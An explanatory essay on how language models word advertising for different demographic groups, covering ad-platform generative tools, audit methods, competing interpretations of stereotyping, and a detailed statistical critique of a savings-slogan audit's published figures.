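# How generative AI words advertising for women and men, young and old, married and single, rich and poor

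## How a language model comes to write an advertisement for a particular group

Market segmentation is the practice of dividing possible buyers into groups and selling to each group differently. Gender, age, marital status and income are among the most familiar categories, partly because advertisers can often find them in a customer's account or estimate them cheaply, and because they correlate with real differences in what people need. A couple with a new baby and a retired widower will probably want different things from a bank. But the categories are crude. Two divorced women of fifty on the same salary may have nothing else in common as customers, and an advertiser that has only those facts must guess the rest.

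Writing advertisements for many segments used to be expensive because a human copywriter needs time for each version. A language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, can produce a version for every segment in seconds. The advertiser only has to name the audience in an instruction, called a targeted prompt, such as "write a slogan for a savings product targeting divorced individuals". It is an open question whether naming the group changes the framing, meaning the qualities, benefits, feelings and activities the message attaches to the product, and how forcefully it urges the reader to act. Most of the direct evidence comes from three audits, of savings slogans (2025), eBay product descriptions (2025) and climate messages (2026).

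### From a prompt to an advertisement

A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and whatever it has written so far. If *x* is the prompt and *y*₁, *y*₂, …, *y*ₙ are the tokens of the advertisement, the probability of the whole text is

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁).

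The name of the group is part of *x*, so it can shift every factor in the product. A small rise in the probability of "fresh" after a prompt containing "divorced" is enough to make slogans for divorced people mention fresh starts more often, without anyone writing a rule to that effect. The program then usually draws each token at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can give a different slogan on the next run.

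Commercial systems add several steps before and after the model writes an advertisement. In *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale*, Liu, Haque and colleagues (2025) describe a system they developed at Amazon for search engine advertisements. It takes a search keyword, fetches the titles and descriptions of matching products, and puts them into a prompt for Claude Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic. Headlines must stay under 30 characters, and the model often exceeded this limit, so the system requests twice as many texts as it needs and shortens them in a second call. A typical search yields 12 headlines and 3 descriptions. Simple rules then remove texts with forbidden terms or bad formatting, and a language model scores the rest from 0 to 5 on relevance and on how general they are.

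The product data are included because a keyword leaves much unspecified. Given "Stanley Cup", a baseline model wrote about ice hockey when the product in demand was a water bottle. Models can also fill in details about people that the keyword doesn't specify. Human reviewers checked 150,000 of the Amazon system's texts and rejected 2.79% of them, giving "bias" as the reason for about 6% of the rejections, or roughly 250 texts. Liu and colleagues use "bias" to mean that the text narrowed the audience by gender, age or a similar trait when the shopper had not, as when someone searches for "birthday gifts" and the advertisement offers birthday gifts for kids. They add that the label does not refer to harmful stereotyping, so the small number doesn't show whether stereotypes are rare or common in the texts.

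The birthday example also shows why it helps to distinguish stated from inferred audience attributes. A stated attribute appears in the prompt, as "divorced" does in the savings example. The model guesses an inferred attribute from clues such as a first name, purchase history or writing style, so an advertiser who never mentions gender may still get copy that assumes one.

Once an advertisement is written, the platform handles its delivery. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, automates this with a suite called Advantage+. The advertiser supplies an objective, a budget, a country and a set of materials, and the system decides who sees which version (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Advantage+*). According to Meta's *Advantage+ Creative*, the software also makes several variations of an individual advertisement and shows each account the one it is most likely to respond to.

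Delivery can therefore create a difference between groups even when the text was not written for any group. Suppose a generator writes five texts from a prompt that names no group, and one of them stresses family. If women click on that text more often, the delivery system could end up showing it mostly to women. Men and women would then see different framings of the same product. An audit of the generated text cannot detect this because it does not cover delivery.

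### What audience data the tools of late 2026 receive

Google's *About text customisation in search campaigns* lists what its software uses to write search advertisements: the advertiser's web domain, the landing page (the page that opens after a click), the existing advertisements and the keywords. As far as Google documents, the software gets no description of the reader. In Google's example, a phone advertiser has written lines such as "Safe and secure", and the software adds "Impressive from every angle" and "Trade-in offers available". Google then shows the combination it predicts will perform best, and uses the generated lines only where it expects them to do better than the advertiser's. *About text customization in Performance Max campaigns* lists similar inputs for another type of Google campaign, namely the landing page, the domain and the materials the advertiser provided.

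Neither list includes age, gender, marital status or income, but this information may still reach the model. Google also refers to "thousands of query signals" without itemising them. A person who searches for "savings account after divorce" has more or less stated their marital status, and a landing page with "for her" at the top indicates gender.

Meta's text generator works from the advertiser's original text, previous advertisements and the content of the business's page, according to Meta's *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API*. In Meta's sample output, "Buy some cool LED TV at cheap price" comes back with "Get your dream LED TV at an unbeatable price!" and three others. Advertisers are supposed to check the suggestions before running them. The trade news site PPC Land reported in June 2026 that more than 8 million advertisers use Meta's generative tools for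 making advertisements, and that an expanded version of the text generator also uses past performance to suggest different message angles. Such a tool may repeat an angle that has worked on a company's existing customers, who may be mostly of one age or sex.

Meta comes closer to naming an audience with its "text personas", which PPC Land listed among the features the company announced in June 2025. A persona is a short description of an imagined typical customer. In *Tailor Text Variations to Personas*, the marketer Jon Loomer quotes Meta's explanation that the software generates personas from the advertiser's account and advertisements. The ones Loomer saw were occupational, such as "Busy digital marketers". Meta adds in the fine print that personas are not targeting categories, so a text written for one persona can reach anybody in the campaign's audience. In October 2026 Meta made it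 easier to tie words to demographics when ads are delivered. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta offers creative targeting for ads*, reported a feature that lets third-party platforms set age ranges and gender for different elements of one campaign.

The clearest documented case of a generator that receives an audience description comes from the software company Adobe. In Adobe's *Create a ChatGPT ad experience*, the user chooses a brand, a product, a persona and a language, types a prompt for the headline, and gets four variants. According to *GenStudio for Performance Marketing Personas*, a persona consists of a name such as "New Savings Acct Clients", a description of one or two sentences, and a list of messaging preferences. Adobe advises users to keep "deep demographic data" out of the description and concentrate on needs and behaviour, but the description is a free text field, so an advertiser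 could presumably still type "divorced women over fifty". The number of versions grows quickly in such a tool. One client in Adobe's *Segment Marketing* targeted five personas in seven industries at three stages of the buying process, which would require 105 versions if each combination had its own text.

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, and shows them to adults on its Free and Go plans. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes a system in which the advertiser supplies a title, a short description and an image in advance. The advertisement appears below the answer and runs on separate systems from the chat model. The system therefore personalizes which advertisement a person sees, but the chatbot does not write a pitch for that person.

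To choose an advertisement, the system uses the current conversation and, if the user has personalisation switched on, may also use past chats and stored memories. Advertisers add "context hints" about the conversations where their product might be relevant. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics* describes the last step as a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In a plain second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the runner-up's bid. With the weighting, an advertisement that suits the conversation can win against a higher bid.

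Advertisers get much coarser controls. OpenAI's *Targeting* lets them choose by place, by type of device or app, and by customer lists that they upload. A list of people the campaign is meant to reach must match at least 25,000 users. There is no setting for gender, age, marital status or income, though an advertiser that already holds such facts could in principle sort its customers before uploading them. Advertisers never see the chats, but people tell ChatGPT about their marriages and debts, so the system that selects advertisements may be using more personal information than any form would ask for. OpenAI does estimate which users are under 18, from signals such as usage patterns and the topics they discuss, to avoid showing them advertisements.

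OpenAI's *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads* asks advertisers to explain who the product is for and to supply many versions of the copy, each with a different angle. OpenAI's "suggested ad drafts" only reuse information from the advertiser's website. Marketing Brew's *OpenAI looks to streamline ChatGPT ad campaign creation with redesigned onboarding experience* (2026) describes a later sign-up process in which the advertiser enters a web address, a model analyses the business and its target customers, and an advertisement is ready in under a minute. The advertiser can edit the result, but the initial description of the customers now comes from the model.

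Legal limits on targeting apply to these advertisements, and platforms add rules about wording. Meta's *Privacy Violations and Personal Attributes* forbids advertisements that assert or imply a reader's age, gender identity or vulnerable financial status, among other traits. An advertisement may say "Meet seniors" but not "Meet other seniors", because "other" implies that the reader is a senior. Marital status is not on the list. If such rules affect tailored copy, they probably shift the tailoring from how an advertisement addresses the reader to how it presents the product, where a reader who sees only her own version has nothing to compare it with.

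### How an audit finds a difference

In an audit, researchers give a model controlled inputs and measure how its outputs differ between groups. Their basic tool is the counterfactual pair, two prompts that are identical except for the group they name. If "write a slogan for a savings product targeting men" and the same prompt with "women" produce different slogans, the difference cannot come from the product, the task or the phrasing.

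Slogans for two groups can differ by chance. Suppose a model uses the word "secure" in half of its slogans, whatever the group. If it writes one slogan for men and one for women, exactly one of the two will contain the word half the time. Auditors therefore run each prompt many times and compare how often the word appears for each group. They often count words from a lexicon, a fixed list that stands for a theme such as empowerment or warmth, instead of a single word.

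Suppose 60 of 100 slogans for women contain a word from a "security" lexicon, compared with 40 of 100 for men. The odds are 60 to 40 for women and 40 to 60 for men, so the odds ratio is 1.5 divided by 0.67, or 2.25, where 1 would mean no difference. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would appear in about one comparison in two hundred. The result is much more convincing if the auditor chose a single lexicon beforehand than if the auditor tested two hundred separate words, since about one of those words should show such a gap by chance.

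The pair alone also doesn't show which group the model treats differently. A baseline prompt, which asks for the slogan without naming a group, helps. If the baseline rate is 41 in 100, naming men barely changed the rate and naming women changed it a lot. If it is 50, naming either group changed the rate by the same amount. The baseline is not a neutral standard, though. A model given no audience may write for a default customer, as the birthday gifts for kids suggest, and a text close to the baseline may just be close to that default.

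Audits that use targeted prompts resemble an advertiser using Adobe's persona tool or typing a request into a chatbot more than one using Google's generator. To test a tool that receives only a landing page, an auditor would have to vary the clues on the page.

### Difference, stereotype and harm

Consider an electric bicycle and two invented advertisements, one from a prompt that names men and one from the same prompt with women.

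> **Men:** Own every hill. 250 watts of power and 80 kilometres of range put you in charge of the road.
>
> **Women:** Gentle help on every hill, so you and the kids arrive smiling. Feel safe all the way to school.

The texts plainly differ, and counting words over many samples is enough to show it. Researchers would call the first agentic, meaning that its words stress ambition, control and independence, and the second largely communal, with words about care, warmth and relationships.

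A word count does not measure whether the second text contains a stereotype, which is a generalisation about a group that someone applies to its members whether or not it fits them. The prompt mentioned women, and the model added children and a school run. Even if more women than men cycle to school with children, the line is a stereotype in this sense because it goes to every woman in the audience, including those with no children. If the prompt had asked for an advertisement to mothers of young children, the same line would have been reasonable.

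Showing that these advertisements cause harm requires another kind of evidence. Representational harm lies in how a text portrays a group. One bicycle advertisement can do little of this harm; the concern is about thousands of texts that all portray women as carers and men as people in charge. Allocational harm lies in what companies offer, charge or deny to a group's members. The women's version of the advertisement omits the motor's power and the range, so a woman comparing bicycles has less information. Whether this puts her at a disadvantage depends on whether she finds the figures elsewhere, which the advertisement can't show.

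One of these findings can also occur without another. If the two texts were identical except that only the men's included a discount code, the wording would contain no stereotype, but there would be a clear allocational harm. If both texts included the line "so simple that even your grandmother can ride it", the stereotype about old women would be obvious to any reader, but comparing the men's and women's versions would show no difference.

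## Four views of what the differences mean

People who agree that a model writes differently for women and men can still disagree about what the difference means. Their positions fall roughly into four views, although people with different views rarely debate each other directly. For example, most researchers who measure political persuasion weren't thinking about savings slogans.

### The stereotype view

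The researchers who audited generated copy mostly read their results as stereotyping. Yilmaz and Ashqar (2025), in *Towards Equitable AI*, asked ChatGPT for savings slogans for seventeen audiences and concluded that the slogans "are not neutral". "Empower" is a flattering word, but they argue that if it turns up much more often for women and divorced people than for men, the slogans as a whole suggest which people need empowering. They also worry that if the model assumes only high earners understand finance, readers on lower incomes will see fewer financial terms and may never consider a product that would suit them. This concern goes beyond how a group is portrayed to what its members end up with.

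Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, audited climate messages and grants that tailoring can make text more relevant and engaging. But Islam argues that targeted text is especially prone to stereotypes, since the model has to personalise a message without misrepresenting the group. This is presumably because a model given only "female, 65 or over" has little else to work with. Tests for toxic language or negative sentiment would miss the problem, since a message to older women about warmth and grandchildren contains neither. Islam therefore also measures how forceful the text is by looking at whether its verbs suggest control, how certain its claims sound, and how many direct commands it contains. These measures could detect a difference between polite messages that tell men what they *will* achieve and women what they *might* consider.

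Kelly, Tahaei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Gender Bias in AI-Generated Product Descriptions*, put more weight on scale. They studied descriptions on eBay, and note that over a third of the world's 2.7 billion online shoppers shop at least weekly. Feminist critics objected to the portrayal of women in advertisements long before language models existed, and the paper doesn't suggest that the models created the problem. But a copywriter with old-fashioned ideas about women affects only a few clients, while a model with the same bias can affect every listing on a platform. Kelly and colleagues argue that product descriptions help define what people consider normal for a man or a woman. They also found a few gendered descriptions of products that nobody had labelled by gender, such as beer signs for a "man cave".

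Stereotypes may also reinforce themselves. Fox and Schuster, in *From Stereotypes to Strategy*, give the example of household products. Advertisers have long aimed these at women, whose clicks then train the delivery system to keep showing them the ads. Fox and Schuster add that people often take an algorithm's output to be objective, which makes the assumptions behind it harder to notice.

### The relevance view

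Several of the eleven marketing and media managers whom Fox and Schuster interviewed in late 2024 took a different view from their interviewers. A freelance art director described AI as a machine and said that "the error always lies with the prompt". On this account, a model asked for copy aimed at women is only following instructions when it writes differently for them. The owner of a graphic design agency argued that marketing should match the way customers see themselves, and doubted that a small contracting business would recognise itself in a picture of four people, two of them women and one dark-skinned. A manager at an event agency left the decision to the client, who "pays the piper".

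Marketing scholars have theoretical reasons to expect tailored copy to work. In an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business, K. Sudhir, a marketing professor at Yale, describes marketing as "fundamentally about persuasion", using material such as language, images and stories. On that view, adapting the words to the reader is part of marketing. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, summarise two theories of why tailoring should help. In the elaboration likelihood model, people think harder about a message that seems relevant to them, which can make it more persuasive. According to social identity theory, people trust a message more if it fits a group they belong to.

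In their own experiments on charity appeals, Caffier and colleagues told the model to tailor "the tone, language, and message to resonate with this audience", and specified the audience's age group, gender, political leaning and whether it was religious. A model that returned the same text for every audience would have failed at the task. A defender of segmentation could add that tailoring also benefits the reader. Someone who has just divorced may need to rebuild her savings, and a slogan that mentions this helps her find the product.

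There is also evidence that tailoring can persuade. *Tailored Truths* (2025) cites work by Tappin and colleagues, who found that targeting by a few demographic facts was 70% more effective than giving everyone the best message. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) concludes from a review of the advertising literature that matching an advertisement to the reader's personality can make it more relevant and persuasive. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky also found an advantage for political advertisements tailored to personality. Their finding supports the relevance view, but they see it as a danger and warn of a "manipulation machine".

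Teeny and Matz argue that researchers should now ask when generative AI improves personalised persuasion, rather than whether it does. According to Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, the pair expect more from tailoring messages to "rich psychological characteristics" than to "simple sociodemographics". Teeny and Matz's argument therefore favours writing a slogan for anxious savers over writing one for divorced savers.

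Some people in advertising would also tailor less. AdExchanger's *Personalization Isn't Everything* describes two customers with the same profile and online behaviour. One is moving into a new home, and the other is replacing a home after a natural disaster. Cheerful copy about a fresh start would suit only the first. The article recommends very fine tailoring for special cases like these and warns brands against using it everywhere.

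### The small-gains view

Tailoring ads to groups, such as men and women, can only help if different messages work best on each group. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, cite research suggesting that persuasive political messages move most people in broadly similar ways. In their experiment, messages that GPT-4 tailored to a reader's demographic and political attributes were no more persuasive overall than its best untargeted message.

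They offer several possible explanations. The best argument for a policy may depend mostly on the policy and very little on the reader. GPT-4 may also be wrong about what the group believes. Or it may know the group's most common opinion and write as if every member held it, which could make the message stereotypical and off-putting. If the last explanation is right, stereotyped copy is bad for the advertiser too.

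Other experiments also found little or no benefit from personalisation. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for customised messages over a generic one. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found a gain from personalisation of less than half a percentage point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence helped about five times as much. If this carries over to advertising, which is far from certain, the women's bicycle advertisement left out its most persuasive material, the figures for power and range.

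The commercial evidence is less direct. Meguellati and colleagues found that AI-generated advertisements beat human-written ones when both used general appeals such as authority or scarcity, but only matched them when both were tailored to personality. The study compared AI with human writers, so it doesn't show whether tailored copy beats general copy.

A small gain also has to cover the cost of wrong guesses. Caffier and colleagues found a penalty in one of their two experiments for appeals that they had tailored to a different kind of reader. A stereotype is a wrong guess about every member of the group whom it doesn't fit. Suppose tailored copy raises a reader's chance of buying by *g* if the description fits and lowers it by *c* if it doesn't, and that the description fits a share *p* of the group. Tailoring then pays only if

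*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *c*.

If a description that doesn't fit a customer reduces sales twice as much as one that fits increases them, it has to fit more than two thirds of the group to raise sales overall. A description that fits 60% of women would lose sales, even though it is true of most of them.

In their reply to Teeny and Matz, Hackenburg and Margetts deny having concluded that personalisation is ineffective, and they expect some future experiments to find an advantage. They defend testing demographic attributes, arguing that campaigns have this information and seldom know anyone's personality. They don't discuss commercial copy, so the full small-gains argument, that stereotyped advertising does harm without much benefit, combines their findings with the harms the auditors describe.

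### The measurement critique

In *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on "bias" in language technology and found that many never explained what was wrong with the behaviour they measured. They argue that calling a system biased is a moral judgement, so researchers should explain which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. Otherwise, researchers risk measuring whatever is convenient. The surveyed papers' methods often didn't match their motives. Thirty papers cited allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

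Research on AI bias still often leaves the term undefined. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed ten years of research and found no working definition of bias in 155 of 189 papers. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025) reports that only 45% of the papers in its narrower field gave clear moral reasons for their choices. Ghosh and Wilson also separate bias from harm. They trace the English word to the game of bowls, where it described the uneven weighting that makes a ball curve. In that sense, every slogan written for a target audience is deliberately biased, but it doesn't necessarily harm anyone.

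The critique applies unequally to the three audits. Yilmaz and Ashqar define bias as a preference that people see as unfair or unjustified, but they measure it by counting words from four lists, and a count cannot show unfairness. Islam's definition of lexical bias, a systematic disparity in word choice between groups, is much easier to measure, but any successful tailoring would meet it, so unfairness still has to be argued separately. Islam acknowledges that the audit measures language, not changes in belief or behaviour. Kelly and colleagues cite Blodgett and colleagues, define their terms and say they study how groups are treated in the text, leaving aside what happens to people afterwards. They also asked expert reviewers to explain the problem with individual descriptions, which is closer to what the critics want.

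Even a well-defined measure may not predict what a model does elsewhere. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) distinguishes between a social pattern that a model can express when prompted, an inference that it states when free to decline, and a change in its decision when the legitimate evidence stays the same. A model might put "fresh start" into slogans for divorced people and still recommend the same account to a divorced and a married customer with identical finances. Scores can also depend on the test. *BiAxisBias* (2026) cites several studies in which conclusions about language models changed with the wording or format of the prompt, so a gap that appears with one template for savings slogans might shrink with another.

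Blodgett and colleagues argue that stereotypes and other representational harms matter in their own right, even when no one is denied a loan as a result, partly because language helps keep social hierarchies in place. An auditor could therefore satisfy them without measuring sales or lending decisions, but would have to explain why particular wording demeans or excludes particular people.

### Four questions that separate the views

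A reliable difference between the texts should still appear when an auditor reruns the prompt, rewords it or tries another model. If the differences vanished, the stereotype view would lose most of its evidence. The relevance view would also be weaker, because advertisers who asked for tailored copy would be getting random variation. So would the small-gains view, since an experiment can't show that tailoring is useless if the model barely tailored anything. Teeny and Matz made roughly this objection to the GPT-4 experiment. If the differences do persist, the measurement critics can no longer object that the scores are unstable, but they can still object to the definitions.

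It is harder to say whether the request or the model causes a difference. An advertiser who names women in a prompt asks for some adaptation without specifying which. The relevance view, which holds that the prompt is always at fault, is weaker if models often add details nobody requested, like the children in the bicycle advertisement, or write gendered copy when the prompt names no gender. If the differences disappear when the advertiser describes a need instead of a group, proponents of the stereotype view have to put more of the blame on advertisers. Either result could be consistent with the other two views.

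Another question is whether generated copy is more stereotyped than human advertising, and whether it exaggerates real differences between groups. Kelly and colleagues call for a comparison with descriptions written by people. If human copy turned out to be just as stereotyped, the models would not be making individual texts worse, and the stereotype view would have to depend on the scale at which they produce them. Generated copy also needs to be compared with real group differences, because human advertising may exaggerate those too. If generated copy exaggerates them, it fits fewer readers than the advertiser assumes, which counts against the relevance view. A close match would weaken the small-gains explanation that tailored messages fail because they are caricatures. Blodgett and colleagues would still raise the moral question of what the copy does to the people it describes.

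The last question is whether the differences affect readers. A large increase in sales from demographic tailoring would count against the small-gains view, and no increase would count against the relevance view's claim that tailoring works. If stereotyped copy left readers' choices and beliefs unchanged, that would undercut the stereotype view's claims about later harm, but not its objection to demeaning portrayals. If the auditors' word counts predicted harm to readers, the measurement critique would be much weaker. Any such study has to choose its outcome carefully. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats how persuasive people find a message and how far their attitudes move as separate outcomes, and a purchase is a further step. Research on the question is also fairly new. Only one study reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly used personalisation.

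## Savings slogans written for seventeen audiences

Of the three audits, only the one on savings slogans covers marital status and income, but its numbers are the hardest to trust. Yilmaz and Ashqar asked ChatGPT for slogans advertising a savings product to 17 audiences and collected about 100 for each, or 1,700 in total. One audience, "any individual", served as a baseline. The other 16 were three genders (male, female and non-binary), three age bands, three marital statuses, three income bands and four levels of education.

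The prompts Yilmaz and Ashqar list all begin "Create a marketing slogan for a savings product targeting" and then name the audience. Each prompt names a single attribute, so the prompts for married and divorced people differ only in marital status. But because no prompt combines two attributes, the audit can't show whether a divorced woman gets a different slogan from a divorced man. The categories also leave out widowed people and anyone earning between $60,000 and $100,000 or between $150,000 and $250,000. Yilmaz and Ashqar also quote a sample prompt with different wording, about people who make $150,000 a year, so it isn't entirely clear that all 100 slogans for a group came from the same instruction.

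They set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to 1.0. If the model gives a token the probability *p*, then at temperature *t* the chance of drawing that token is proportional to *p* raised to the power 1/*t*. A temperature of 1.0 therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, a word that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely, and the slogans become more alike. A setting of 1.0 is sensible for an audit because it samples what the model would write over many requests, instead of a few of its most likely lines.

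They identify the model only as ChatGPT, accessed through OpenAI's programming interface. That interface has offered many models over the years, so without a version or a date nobody can run the same test again.

### What the slogans look like

Yilmaz and Ashqar print one slogan for each audience. These are eight of the seventeen.

| Audience | Sample slogan |
|---|---|
| Anyone | "Save Smarter, Achieve More!" |
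| Men | "Savings made easy, man-style!" |
| Women | "Savings made beautiful. Empowering women, one dollar at a time!" |
| Single people | "Secure your solo savings journey with us, because every dollar counts!" |
| Married people | "Grow your happily ever after together - Unleash the power of savings!" |
| Divorced people | "Rebuild your nest egg after divorce: Our savings solution for your fresh start!" |
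| Lowest income band | "Secure Savings for Every Earners: Unlock the Power of Every Dollar!" |
| Highest income band | "Unlock Greater Wealth with Our Elite Savings Solution for High-Earners!" |

Each slogan is much more about the audience than the product. The prompt contained no interest rate, fees or minimum deposit, so the model had little to work with except the group. A bank that supplied those facts would probably get slogans that differed less. About half of the sixteen targeted samples name their audience more or less outright, including one for "the wise and experienced 40+" and a "Bachelor's Degree Special", an offer that wasn't in the prompt. Many advertisers would reject such lines. The one for people over 40 might also break Meta's rule against implying a reader's age.

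Some of the samples are stereotypes in the sense used here. "Savings made beautiful" links a bank account to beauty because the customer is a woman. The slogan for divorced people is harder to classify, because it implies that the divorce used up the reader's savings, which is true of many divorced people but not all. Someone who holds the relevance view could fairly reply that an advertiser who requests a slogan for divorced people is asking for something like this.

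One sample per group can't show how common such lines were; to learn that, an auditor has to count them across many slogans. If only one in a hundred slogans for men mentioned manliness, a batch of 100 would still contain at least one such slogan 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and an author looking for a striking example would find it. Tailoring also varies a great deal from text to text. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues had three models write 240 advertisements for women, men, young adults and older adults. Some texts addressed the audience openly, while others showed no clear tailoring, and rewriting the prompts barely reduced the inconsistency.

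### From slogans to percentages

Yilmaz and Ashqar counted words from four lexicons. The empowerment lexicon has 34 entries, such as "confidence", "thrive" and "independence". The financial lexicon has 31, such as "interest rate", "wealth" and "dividends". The benefits and features lexicon has 36, such as "secure", "cashback" and "mobile app". The demographic-specific lexicon has 51, such as "retirement", "kids", "elite" and "bespoke".

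The lists fit the slogans rather badly. "Beautiful", "man-style" and "happily ever after" appear in none of them, so the most obviously gendered and marital language in the samples adds nothing to any score. "Start" and "nest egg" count as demographic-specific, but the idea of rebuilding a life after divorce does not count towards empowerment. The financial lexicon includes "savings", which a slogan for a savings product can hardly avoid, while at least nine other entries concern loans, mortgages or credit cards and would rarely come up. A high financial score may therefore reflect little more than the use of "savings" instead of "save". Some entries also appear in two lists: "support" counts towards both empowerment and benefits, and "growth" towards both empowerment and demographic-specific language.

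The counts then go into a score that Yilmaz and Ashqar call relative bias. They divide a group's count by the number of entries in the lexicon, divide the result by the total count for that lexicon across all groups, and multiply by 100. If *c* is the group's count, *L* the size of the lexicon and *N* the total, then

relative bias = 100 × *c* / (*L* × *N*).

Suppose the 1,700 slogans contained 500 empowerment words, 100 of them in the slogans for women. The score for women would be 100 × 100 / (34 × 500), or about 0.6%. *L* and *N* are the same for every group, so they cancel out in a comparison of two groups on the same lexicon. If the score for women is four times the score for men, the slogans for women contained four times as many of the lexicon's words.

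The score does not account for slogan length. A longer slogan has more chances to include a listed word, and the sample slogan for women has ten words while the one for men has four. If slogans for women were generally longer, they would score higher on all four lexicons even without any difference in emphasis.

### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

To find out whether the differences exceeded chance, Yilmaz and Ashqar used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two whole distributions instead of two averages. For each group it uses the cumulative distribution function, *F*(*x*), which here would be the share of slogans with *x* or fewer words from a lexicon. The test statistic *D* is the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

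*D* = max |*F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*)|.

In an invented example, 60 of 100 baseline slogans contain no empowerment word and 90 contain at most one. Of 100 slogans for women, 35 contain none and 75 contain at most one. No slogan in either group has more than two. The gaps between the groups are 0.25 at zero words, 0.15 at one and 0 at two, so *D*, the largest gap, is 0.25. With groups of this size, chance alone produces a *D* above roughly 0.19 less than one time in twenty, so this difference would count as statistically significant.

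Yilmaz and Ashqar considered several alternatives, including the chi-square test and Welch's *t*-test, but preferred this test because it is sensitive to differences anywhere in the distribution. The choice is defensible, but the test works best on measurements that can take any value, such as heights. Most slogans contain zero, one or two listed words, and with so many ties the test tends to miss real differences. Comparing sixteen groups with the baseline on four lexicons also requires 64 tests, about three of which would pass the usual threshold by chance.

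Readers can't apply any of this to Yilmaz and Ashqar's results, because they print no value of *D* and no *p*-value (the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance). Instead, they describe the curves in words. For example, they write that younger people have "a steeper curve" for empowerment terms, and take this to mean that slogans for them use such terms more often. If the curve plots words per slogan, a steeper curve only means that the slogans have similar counts, and the group with more words has the lower curve.

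### The published figures

The table gives the relative bias percentages for the gender, age, marital status and income groups, with the four education groups added together. The last two rows compare the sum of each column with the largest sum that the formula allows.

| Group | Empowerment | Financial | Benefits and features | Demographic-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 3.5 | 1.43 | 1.48 | 1.01 |
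| Women | 14.0 | 5.71 | 5.92 | 4.02 |
| Non-binary people | 3.5 | 1.43 | 1.48 | 1.01 |
| Aged 18–25 | 3.75 | 2.75 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| Aged 25–40 | 2.25 | 1.65 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| Aged 40+ | 1.5 | 1.1 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Single | 4.93 | 2.46 | 4.78 | 2.8 |
| Married | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Divorced | 8.1 | 4.98 | 9.66 | 5.67 |
| $10,000–$60,000 | 4.08 | 7.68 | 3.24 | 7.2 |
| $100,000–$150,000 | 2.04 | 3.84 | 1.62 | 3.6 |
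| $250,000+ | 0.68 | 1.28 | 0.54 | 1.2 |
| Four education groups, total | 18.0 | 15.68 | 3.15 | 10.96 |
| **Sum of the column** | 67.3 | 50.5 | 53.4 | 49.1 |
| **Largest possible sum** | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

Taken at face value, the differences are large. Slogans for women score 14.0% on empowerment, against 3.5% for men. Those for divorced people score 8.1%, against 0.97% for married people. Slogans for the lowest income band score 7.68% on financial terms, against 1.28% for the highest. Slogans for the youngest adults score the highest of the three age bands on every measure, especially benefits and features. Yilmaz and Ashqar interpret the gender gap as a sign that the slogans stress empowerment for women, and suggest the figures for divorced people may reflect marketing to people who want stability after a divorce.

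Yilmaz and Ashqar generated baseline slogans for "any individual" but include no row for that audience, so even if the percentages were sound, readers couldn't tell from them which group the model treats differently.

### Checking the figures

Readers can check these percentages with simple arithmetic. The easiest rows to start with are those for men and non-binary people, which are identical in all four columns. If each group's slogans contained about 20 words from a lexicon, the two counts would match exactly about one time in sixteen. The odds of a match on all four separate lexicons would be roughly one in 60,000, even if the two groups had the same underlying rates.

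The ratios are stranger because they are almost the same in every column. Women's scores are 4.00, 3.99, 4.00 and 3.98 times men's, and rounding to two decimals is enough to explain why some aren't exactly 4. The three age bands are always in the ratio 5:3:2, and the three income bands 6:3:1.

Separate word counts would be very unlikely to produce the same ratios for every lexicon. Even if slogans for women really did tend to contain four times as many words from each lexicon, with typical counts of 80 for women and 20 for men, chance would often move the men's count by four or five in either direction, so the ratio would vary between about 3.3 and 5.2 from one lexicon to the next. Overlap between the lexicons can't explain the pattern either, since the financial list shares no entry with the other three and has the same ratios.

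The constant ratios also undercut Yilmaz and Ashqar's main conclusion, that the slogans emphasise different themes for different groups. A difference in framing would change the proportions of the themes, but men's empowerment score is 2.45 times their financial score, and so is women's. By these figures, the slogans for women contain more listed words of every kind than those for men, in exactly the same proportions. The proportions also stay the same across the age bands and the income bands.

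Marital status is an exception. Divorced people score about 8 times as high as married people on empowerment, 10 times on financial terms, 17 times on benefits and 9 times on demographic-specific terms, and real counts would be uneven in this way. But these rows, like the rest of the table, fail the next check.

The formula limits the sum of each column. The counts of all the groups on one lexicon add up to *N*, so their scores add up to 100 × *N* / (*L* × *N*), or 100 / *L*, and to slightly less without the baseline. For the 34 empowerment words, the limit is 2.9%, but the sixteen printed scores add up to 67.3%. The score for women alone, 14.0%, is nearly five times the limit, so it would be impossible even if every empowerment word in the 1,700 slogans had appeared in a slogan for women.

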